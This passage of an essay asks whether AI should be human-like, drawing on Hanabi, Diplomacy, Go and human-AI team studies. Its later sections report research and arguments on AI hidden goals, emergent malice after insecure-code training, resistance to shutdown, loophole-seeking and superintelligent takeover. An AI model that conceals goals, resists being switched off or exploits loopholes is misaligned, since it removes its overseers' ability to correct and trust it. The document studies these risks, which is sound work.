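Cooperating in a kitchen is largely a matter of keeping out of the way. The card game Hanabi is a better test of the communication argument, because success depends on what players manage to tell each other. Together they have to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. They can communicate only through a small supply of hints, each of which points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number.

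Good players therefore give hints an extra meaning. Self-play agents do this too, but in ways that nobody else can guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was safe to play. The code is efficient, but another training run could just as easily have settled on blue. If agents must make ten arbitrary choices like this, each between two equally likely options, two separately trained agents have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all of them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, and the pairs scored only slightly above zero.

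A method called Other-Play avoids many of these codes by treating the colours as interchangeable during training. An agent can't rely on "red" having a special meaning if its partner may have swapped red and blue. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for this and other agents, including these three:

| Agent | With its copy | With other machines | With people |
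|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| SAD+AUX (self-play) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

These numbers come from different studies with different players and partners, so small differences mean little. But SAD+AUX got nearly twice as many points as the Intentional AI when each played with its copy, and far fewer when each played with people. Doing well with other machines didn't guarantee doing well with people either. The Intentional AI's rules come from Grice's principles of conversation, such as relevance. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site.

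### Scores and preferences

Siu and colleagues then had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. They didn't tell the players which was which. They expected Other-Play to score higher and players to prefer it, since its designers had built it for unfamiliar partners. The scores did not differ significantly, and the players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure.

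People may like partners who follow human conventions, but SmartBot and Other-Play differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that. Also, 29 players are too few to rule out a modest difference in scores.

In a larger experiment with 241 people, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for features of an agent that predict whether people will like playing with it (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). The team's score in the game predicted this only weakly. It apparently matters more that the agent avoids moves that look senseless, such as discarding a card already known to be playable.

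An agent can avoid that without being particularly human-like. The experiment didn't include any agents that imitate people, because their developers hadn't released them, so we can't tell from it whether players would have liked such an agent best. It did include agents trained by off-belief learning. The simplest of these uses no conventions and relies on what the hints literally reveal. It averaged 21.3 points when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 24.2 for a version that reasons several steps further about its partner. Partners who share only the rules can therefore earn most of the points in Hanabi.

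If scores don't capture what people want from a partner, researchers need another way to measure it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this, based partly on the reactions of 94 people who each played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learning agent.

### Finding allies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they can rarely make progress without help from a rival. Everybody moves at once, and in the "no-press" version players can't talk. If two allies want to attack a province, one must move in and the other must support that exact move. Either ally could take either role, but the plan fails if both choose the same one.

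*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play with no human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there are no allies to find, DORA decisively beat top human players. In the full game, where seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent of the points each, DORA got 11 percent against six copies of SearchBot, an agent trained on human games. A single SearchBot against six DORAs got 1.1 percent.

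DORA had found a way of playing in which outsiders couldn't compete, so it wasn't simply a weak player. But it was itself an outsider among players who had learned from people. The same thing happened between two DORAs from separate training runs, each of which got between 3 and 8 percent when it played alone against six copies of the other.

The next year, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but tied it to human habits. They started from a program that imitates human players, and penalised moves that such players rarely make. Leaving out a small technical term, the probability of a move is proportional to

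(how often people make it) × e^(expected score / λ),

where λ sets the strength of the tie. Say that people in a certain position make move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, and that A leads to an expected score of 0.20 and B to 0.25. If λ is 0.1, a player chooses B about 15 percent of the time. If λ is 0.01, the better score counts for more, and the player chooses B about 94 percent of the time.

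The resulting agent, Diplodocus, assumes that players differ in how closely they follow human habits, with λ anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001, so it is almost free to play whatever it expects to score best, while still expecting fairly human play from others.

In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 percent, and DORA averaged 13 percent. BRBot, an agent that had learned the best replies to an imitation of people, averaged 23 percent. Each agent played only 50 games, so the margins of error are large. The better Diplodocus's lead over DORA is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing, but its lead over BRBot is only about 0.7 times. The tournament therefore shows that learning from human games helps, but not how best to do it.

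Starting from human play isn't enough by itself. An agent that first learned to imitate people and then trained freely by self-play drifted away from human moves. In games among a mixed group of agents, its average score was 15 percent, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 percent.

Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

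### Is a human-like machine easier to predict?

In these games the machine mostly had to predict the person. People also have to predict the machine, and Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, think human-likeness helps with this. If a machine reasons and behaves as people do, people can put themselves in its place as they do with each other, which takes less effort than working out a partner that thinks differently.

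"Human-like" here means mainly that the machine's judgements resemble people's, including their mistakes, doubts and spread of opinion. "Human-level" means that it gets as many answers right as people do. A pocket calculator does long division at well above human level, but it isn't human-like, because it doesn't make the mistakes people make, such as forgetting to carry.

The claim is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Its experiment is about measuring human-likeness. In it, 117 people answered questions from nine tests of skills such as moral judgement and detecting irony, and on average they agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time. A model with a perfect score on such a test therefore wouldn't be very human-like. The paper cites Carroll and colleagues, among others, for the benefit to teamwork, but the successful agent in that study did better because it expected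 its partner to behave like a human. This doesn't show that people found the agent easier to predict because it was like them.

Ying and colleagues themselves say it is still unclear which uses would benefit most from human-like AI. They add that copying human errors may do harm in tasks with a correct answer, such as proving theorems.

A study of language models gives the claim some indirect support. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's answers. People saw whether a model had got one question right, and judged whether it would get another right. Their guesses followed consistent patterns, which often didn't match the models' abilities. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. Someone who sees a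 model solve a hard physics problem may trust it to count the letters in a word, because a physicist could do both. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may have different weaknesses, but the problem doesn't depend on a particular model. People would misjudge a machine less often if its strengths and weaknesses went together as a person's do.

### A machine that stays the same

People can also learn to predict a machine that isn't like them, if its behavior follows a pattern they can learn. Suppose a program reads 100 medical scans and gets the 80 clear ones right and the 20 blurred ones wrong. A radiologist who has worked with it for a while knows this, so she accepts its readings of the clear scans and reads the blurred ones herself. She gets 18 of those right, which brings the total to 98.

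Now the developer releases an update that is right on 90 out of 100 scans. It reads every blurred scan correctly but makes 10 errors on clear ones. The radiologist hasn't noticed the change, so she goes on accepting the program's readings of clear scans and reading the blurred ones herself. Together they get 70 + 18 = 88 right, which is 10 fewer than before, even though the program alone now gets 10 more right.

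In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that made an AI more accurate could make the team of person and AI less accurate, because it conflicted with what users had learned about the old version. In their experiments, people had to decide when to rely on the AI's advice. The researchers proposed training updates with an extra penalty for errors that the old version didn't make. This makes the new version more like the old one without making it more human-like.

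The radiologist needed the program's mistakes to follow a stable pattern that she could recognise, but they didn't have to be the mistakes a human would make. A machine can have such a pattern without being human-like, and people often don't have one. In the hospital corridor, for example, a colleague fails to keep right one time in ten.

A machine can also show people what it is about to do. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of *Overcooked* that predicts the agent's next few moves and draws them on the screen as a row of fading arrows. If the arrows go right, right and up, the agent is probably taking its onion to the top-left pot. The player can step aside without knowing how the agent chose that pot. The arrows make the agent's intentions legible, though they are only as good as the predictions behind them.

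### Strangers and colleagues

Whether consistency is enough depends a lot on how well people know the machine. Once the nurse has learned that the robot always keeps left, she can pass it safely every time, compared with 82 percent of the time when she and her colleagues pass each other. But a visitor who has never met the robot will pass it safely only 10 percent of the time. The robot would match the 82 percent overall if four out of five of its encounters were with people who know its habit.

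The hospital could put up a sign, but it would be simpler to make the robot keep right, which is no worse than keeping left. The nurse could still learn the robot's habit, so the case for following human conventions is strongest where machines deal with strangers who have no time to learn, as a self-driving car does at every junction. It is weaker for an autopilot, because a pilot can spend weeks learning its habits.

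Following a convention makes a machine human-like in a very narrow respect. The robot has to take the same side that people take, but it doesn't have to share their reasons or make their mistakes. The *Overcooked* experiments suggest that it may not even have to know the convention beforehand, if it has practised with enough different partners to notice what its current partner is doing. A code like Hanabi's is harder to pick up that way, because a player may finish a whole game before working out what the hint "red" was supposed to mean.

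## When does it help that a machine thinks differently from people?

A robot in a corridor should follow people's conventions, but a second opinion is less useful when it comes from someone who thinks the same way. A doctor who asks a colleague to check an X-ray gains nothing if the colleague always makes the same mistakes, however well they understand each other. Some writers therefore reject the argument for human-like AI and think machines are useful largely because they don't think like people.

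### The case for difference

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the alienness of AI its "chief asset" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He thinks it is a mistake to rank minds on a single scale, with animals below people and future AIs above them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that don't exist in nature, much as they built aeroplanes with propellers and fixed wings although birds flap theirs. He suggests that solving some hard problems will require first inventing a new way of thinking that can work with human minds, then combining the two.

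Kelly's case depends on an alien mind "that can work with human minds", but he doesn't explain how it would do so, and the communication argument denies that a very alien mind could. He may also exaggerate how alien AI has to be. He claims that only something like brain tissue could think much as people do at a practical speed, but networks running on ordinary chips have learned to sort pictures into fairly human categories.

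In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) also want machines that differ from people, partly for moral reasons. They reject four motives for copying human intelligence: company in the universe, the challenge, scientific insight and cheap labour. They assume that a machine with human-like intelligence and psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. Someone who builds such a machine for the challenge puts the risk on the machine, unlike a mountaineer, who risks his own life. They compare this to having a baby out of boredom. A machine built for company might end up as an exhibit or a pet, and a human-like worker that someone owns would be a slave.

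These objections are strong if machines with human feelings are possible and might be conscious, which Dietrich and colleagues neither assert nor rule out. They have little force against machines that only share human concepts, because a photo program can file pictures under "birthday party" without feeling fear. The objection to the scientific motive is weaker. Dietrich and colleagues say nobody can build a human-level mind first and find out how it works afterwards, but engineers built language models without knowing how they would add 36 and 59, and found out by examining the computations inside one.

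Dietrich and colleagues want AI to complement humans because humans "are not in short supply". They point out that people almost always think with the help of notebooks, laptops or colleagues. An AI should make such a partnership as capable as possible by being good at what people are bad at. For example, people cling to their beliefs despite contrary evidence, so an adviser that did the same would be little help.

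Dietrich and colleagues still want AI to resemble people in one respect, which is being a good team player. It should recognise when a problem is too hard for it, work out who could help, explain what it is doing and care about its partners' goals. To do this it needs a model of other minds, including their weaknesses, but it doesn't need a human mind, just as a beekeeper can predict bees without being much like one. So they accept that a machine must communicate well to be a good colleague, but think it can do so without being a copy of the people it works with.

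### Two judges who are each wrong a fifth of the time

If a person and a machine answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 20 wrong, the number they both get wrong depends on how strongly their errors correlate.

To calculate this, write 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each judge then has an average of p, which is 0.2 here, and a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.16. Multiplying the two judges' numbers for a question gives 1 only if both are wrong, so the average of these products is the share of questions they both get wrong. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, p², plus the covariance. When the variances are equal, the covariance is the correlation r times that variance. So the share they both get wrong is

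p² + r·p(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.16r.

When they disagree, one of them must be right, so a perfect referee would lose only the questions that both get wrong. The last column assumes a referee who picks the right side in three disagreements out of four:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Score with a perfect referee | Score with a fairly good referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 90 |
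| 0 (independent) | 4 | 32 | 96 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 16 | 88 | 84 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The more the two judges' errors differ, the more the judges can gain from working together. But a referee who settles disagreements by tossing a coin scores 80 on average in every row, the same as either judge alone. With independent errors, a referee who picks the right side in only one disagreement out of four scores 72, which is worse than ignoring one of the judges. So a person and a machine can do better together than either alone (complementarity) only if they make different errors and there is some way to tell who is right.

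In the row with a negative correlation, each judge tends to be right where the other is wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that in this case a decision maker can find strategies that are guaranteed to improve the expected result, even without knowing exactly how good each side's information is.

If a machine makes mistakes similar to people's, it agrees with them more often, but its agreement is also less informative. If the errors are independent, the person and the machine agree on 68 questions and are right on 64 of them, or 94 percent. If the errors correlate at 0.5, they agree on 84 and are right on 72, or 86 percent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook this correlation and treat a machine's agreement as independent confirmation.

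### Pairing people with image classifiers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how far people and machines differ. They took 1,200 photos of things such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each to four different degrees. 145 people sorted the pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks did the same task, giving a probability for each category. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

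Some pictures fooled nearly everyone but hardly any of the networks, and others did the reverse. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. (These correlations are between underlying scores for the categories, not between right and wrong answers, so they can't go into the formula above.)

The mixed pairs often did better than both pairs of people and pairs of networks. A person could gain more from a network less accurate than they were than from a second person. But the advantage depended on the person and the network being about equally accurate. The weakest network didn't always help, and the researchers calculated that if partners differ too much in accuracy, a mixed pair won't do better even when the partners are completely uncorrelated.

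Confidence also mattered a lot. With the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 74.8 percent of the time when the statistical model used both sides' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes, but 63.6 percent of the time when it used only their answers. Confidence is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning that a judge who is 90 percent sure is right about 90 percent of the time. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists calibration as the first condition for a team to beat both its members.

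Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good advice from an AI should be as independent of human judgement as possible. In their experiment, the benefit came from people and networks processing the pictures differently, and the two only had to share 16 category names and a way to express confidence. The networks they used are old, and the mistakes of newer ones may resemble people's more closely or less closely.

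### When people have the last word

In that study, the statistical model made the final judgment. In most real uses of AI, a person has to decide whether to believe the machine, and people often get this wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

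They expressed each result as a difference between average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, an effect of −0.23 means a score 2.3 points lower. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (+0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Effect compared with the better of the two |
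|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Creative work may divide more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI doing the routine parts.

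Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent, so people changed the AI's right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected its mistakes. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. People made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems, so they usually had the final decision even when the AI was better at the task.

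Better AI hasn't solved this problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which was rare in the older experiments. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The margin of error for −0.35 overlaps with that for the earlier −0.23, so these figures don't show that the gap has grown. The −0.35 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

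In the new analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. A plausible reason is that a person who hands over the parts the machine does best no longer has to judge every answer. But experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so the division may not be the cause.

It may also matter whether people find out afterwards if they or the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. When people got both explanations and feedback on outcomes, the teams tended to do better than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse. The paper suggests that explanations help mainly when feedback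 lets people learn how reliable the AI is. It calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly, because comparing existing studies can't settle this.

### What Go players learned

People can also learn from a machine's way of thinking. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues cite it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. Much stronger programs soon followed, including some that had never studied a human game.

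Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. They scored the human move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 51 percent chance when KataGo's gave 54 percent scored 97. The average quality of moves changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

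Players also began to depart from known games earlier. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that made the sequence unlike any earlier game in their records. Before the new programs, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards they still scored lower, but only by about 0.09 points. Each game has only one novel move, so these moves can directly account for only about 3 percent of the overall improvement, though a good new opening may also lead to better moves later.

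The players did more than repeat the programs' moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment also suggests they did. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, mentions that Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new software and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

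Still, the programs didn't transform every part of the game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly their first two moves. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. The experiments of Japanese players in the early 1930s had been far more radical. These findings are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, because players can improve a great deal within familiar openings, but they suggest that human players had already found many of the ideas the programs favoured.

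Go is well suited to learning from a machine that gives no reasons. A player who wonders why a move is good can try another and, within seconds, see the program's estimate of their chance of winning fall. They can do this as often as they like.

### Which differences help

The Go programs helped people because they searched further than any player could and found what players had missed. The image classifiers helped because they made different mistakes from people. In both cases, people benefited from the difference without having to think like the machine.

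A machine that makes different mistakes from people is much less useful if nobody can predict its mistakes. The radiologist who knew that her program failed on blurred scans could read those herself. If its errors had been scattered at random, she wouldn't have known which scans to read, even if she never made the same mistakes.

Reasons that people can't understand are harder to avoid, because they may have the same source as the machine's advantage. Dietrich and colleagues note that AlphaFold represents proteins in far more dimensions than people use. This lets it detect relationships that people can't see, but also prevents it from describing them in human terms. That is a minor problem for a crystallographer, who can check a prediction against X-ray measurements. It is a serious one for a city council deciding whether to close a hospital, because the council has no such test.

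## Must a machine that serves people want what people want?

A city council would worry less about reasons it can't follow if it knew that the machine advising it was trying to do what the city wanted. The machine might not need human motives for this, since it is possible to work out what others want without wanting it too. A fly fisher, for example, has to know which insects the trout are eating but doesn't have to want to eat them.

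A fisher who models trout can predict what they will do and work out what they want. The fisher would share their motives only by wanting the same things. Many useful machines have to model people, but it is less clear that any of them has to share people's motives.

### Guessing a goal from a choice

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley described what is now usually called an assistance game, in which a robot has to model a person. The person and the robot get the same score, which depends on how well things go for the person. But only the person knows what earns points, and the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Russell later built on this with a general proposal that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what these are and learn about them from people's behaviour.

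The 2016 paper says that the robot shouldn't copy the person's wants. If a person wants coffee in the morning, the robot should make coffee, not want coffee itself.

Suppose that Ana cares either about a quick breakfast or about a tasty one, and her kitchen robot starts out thinking that these are equally likely. It then sees her take the instant coffee instead of the beans. According to its model of her, she would do this 90 percent of the time if she cared about speed and 20 percent of the time if she cared about taste. The probability that she cares about speed is now

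0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

So the robot makes toast instead of pancakes. It doesn't have to care about speed or taste itself, but it needs the right percentages.

Perhaps the beans are on a high shelf, so Ana would take the instant coffee 80 percent of the time even if she cared about taste. Then seeing her take it once should make the robot only 53 percent sure that she cares about speed. Watching her for longer makes the mistake worse. After five mornings of instant coffee, the robot is more than 99.9 percent sure, when it should be 64 percent sure. A robot that assumed people always choose what suits them best would have ruled out taste on the first morning.

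A bad model can also stop the robot from accepting corrections. In 2017 the same four researchers showed that a robot that is uncertain about a person's wishes can have a reason to let her switch it off, because she will presumably do so only when it is about to do something she doesn't want. Say the robot is 80 percent sure that Ana has finished with some papers on the table. Throwing them out is worth 10 points if she has, and costs 20 if she hasn't:

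- If the robot doesn't ask, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.
- If it asks and Ana always judges correctly, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points.
- If it asks and she gives the wrong answer a share e of the time, it can expect 8 − 12e points.

The last figure falls below 4 when e is more than a third. So a robot that wrongly believes Ana errs half the time will throw out the papers without asking her.

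In both cases, the robot fails because it misunderstands Ana, and giving it a taste for coffee wouldn't help. Its motives are very unlike a person's, since its only aim is for Ana to get what she wants, whereas even a devoted butler also wants wages and time off. But an assistance game assumes the robot has this aim and doesn't explain how to give it to a real machine. The game also keeps the robot's model of people separate from its aims, and the two may be harder to keep apart in a language model.

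### How a model of people can become a character

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, a stage called pre-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model has to model people to do this well. One of their examples is a story that a Claude model helped to write after pre-training alone. In the story, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, and David, who secretly wants the job himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing this story sensibly requires keeping track of what Linda and David each want and know.

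In post-training, developers adjust the model so that it gives users helpful answers. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think this mainly selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", from the many the model has learned to imitate. They collect a good deal of evidence for this idea, which they don't claim to have invented.

Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it unexpectedly began to express a desire to harm people. This makes sense if the training changes what sort of character the Assistant is, because someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious. The side effect disappeared when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, which a decent programmer might write on request.

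In another test, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model added "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example in accounts of AI takeover, and it is hard to see how Anthropic's training could have rewarded that goal. The model was most likely filling in what an AI with a secret goal would say.

Other research supports the claim that the characters come from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines 17 snapshots of OLMo-3 7B from different points in its pre-training. It looks for patterns of internal activity that researchers can add to make the model's text more "evil", for example. These patterns appear early and stay stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that a simple program can detect emotion in a model's internal activity as well before post-training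 as after it. This doesn't show that the model has emotions, since a model that only predicted emotional writing would also need to represent them.

A character made this way may not be very coherent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as what stays the same across everything one speaker writes, above all the speaker's values. It warns that the Assistant may instead be a patchwork of many speakers, with values that nobody intended.

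Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The underlying model might have aims of its own and play the character to further them. Or it might be more like an operating system, which runs the character but has no aims. In that case, users only have to worry about the Assistant's motives, which may be fairly human.

### Would a human-like computer go mad in service?

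The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued, in a passage reposted in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), that an intelligent alien from a social species might well resent free riders, because evolution tends to give social creatures such motives. An AI needn't have any of these motives, so complexity alone doesn't support the prediction in Heinlein's *Friday* that a computer as complex as a human mind will go mad in service.

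Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. But they reject the argument that AIs will take revenge for being overworked and unpaid. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that a machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuitry that makes people vengeful.

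A computer with human motives would not necessarily go mad, and the Stablecross post makes two sound objections to the idea that it would. If people can adapt to failing bodies, a human mind could presumably adapt to living in a computer. And if a human-like computer is no more bound to obey than a person is, its owners should expect a strike at least as much as a breakdown. They could threaten to unplug it, but some people would rather die than be slaves. The post's claim that tyranny never survives is less helpful, since many tyrannies have lasted longer than the lives of the people under them.

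Language models didn't evolve, but they could have picked up something like resentment from the human writing they learned from, which includes many complaints about work. Alex Imas, Andrew Hall and Jeremy Nguyen looked for such resentment in an experiment, which Imas describes in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. According to Fortune's *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*, they ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, varying the workload, the manager's tone, the fairness of the pay and the stakes. In the "grinding" condition, the agents had to do the same task over and over.

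The grinding work made Sonnet 4.5 noticeably more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, and more likely to say that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. The other two models didn't change in this way. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026), the agents' treatment and pay made no big difference to their attitudes.

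A human worker would probably mind a rude boss and unfair pay at least as much as a dull task. So this behavior looks more like a model continuing a familiar story, in which people with monotonous jobs start to talk about unions, than like resentment. Consistent with this reading, Gemini 3 Pro wrote "remember the feeling of having no voice" in a note to its successor, but then advised the successor to carry out the task as given.

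The experiment measured what the agents said in surveys, tweets and opinion pieces. Such talk does little harm, but a character that also acted like an aggrieved worker could do a lot of harm, whether or not it felt anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to a breakdown while playing Pokémon. It sometimes expressed panic and seemed to reason worse when it did, though the panic was about the game rather than about having to take orders.

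These systems also don't seem to despair over not being human. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

So the prediction in *Friday* is wrong about computers in general, but a machine that learns to talk from people may pick up some of their complaints too. This isn't inevitable, because developers have some control over what it learns. Marks and colleagues recommend including better examples of AI characters in the training text.

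### Can a machine with alien motives be safe?

If a machine can do without human motives, it might still matter what motives it has instead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sums up the main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book roughly like this:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
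2. What such an AI wants most is a world that is basically worthless to people.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if people build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it will take over and make the world worthless to them.

Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they use human concepts, whatever they aim at. A machine that only cared about making paperclips would qualify, as long as it had the same concept of a paperclip as people do. So his question is mostly about concepts, and a machine could meet his standard without wanting what people want.

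Carlsmith has doubts about the first step. Natural selection couldn't make early humans aim directly at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. AIs, by contrast, learn early on what people mean by honesty and helpfulness. They could understand these concepts without caring about them, but understanding them makes training more likely to produce motives based on them. He still finds it plausible that AIs' motives will be strange.

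He mainly objects that strange motives needn't be disastrous. He accepts that an AI that reshaped the world to suit its values would need exactly the right ones. But he wants people to build AIs that follow instructions and reject "rogue" actions, such as resisting being shut down, and he thinks this leaves more room for error. An image classifier whose concept of a cat differs slightly from ours can still recognise nearly every ordinary photo of one. The difference would matter much more if the classifier had to produce the most cat-like image possible.

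One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts also agree in the cases that matter after training. Two honest people may also disagree about an odd hypothetical case without either being a liar.

The comparison with cat photos is weakest when the AI can gain from the difference between honesty and schmonesty, because cat photos aren't chosen to exploit a classifier's mistakes. Suppose the AI has 1,000 plans for making money, half of them dishonest, and schmonesty rules out all but ten of the dishonest ones. If the AI picked one of the remaining 510 plans at random, it would pick a dishonest one about 2 percent of the time. But if dishonesty pays, those ten may be the most profitable plans left, and an AI looking for the highest profit would then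 choose one of them every time.

Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, but points out that an AI with perfectly human concepts could also look for loopholes. Part of his remedy is to limit what the AI can do, so that fewer dangerous plans are available to it.

He also concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations. If we knew that a classifier recognised cats the way people do, we would be more confident that it would label the next photo correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as the main danger, because a superintelligent AI would have more options and so would constantly face situations unlike its training. Carlsmith replies that developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. This may be possible, but developers would have to be patient.

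Another of his worries, much like *Friday*, is that advanced minds may have a strong tendency to pursue their own ends rather than act as willing servants. Even without resentment, a machine with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards.

Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange, alien drives, and he hopes that earlier AIs can help people find an alternative. In his next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he adds that people will have to extend their concepts to a world transformed by AI, and will want AI's help. An AI whose concept of honesty only partly matches ours might extend it in ways we would reject.

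### Is a machine safer if it is more like us?

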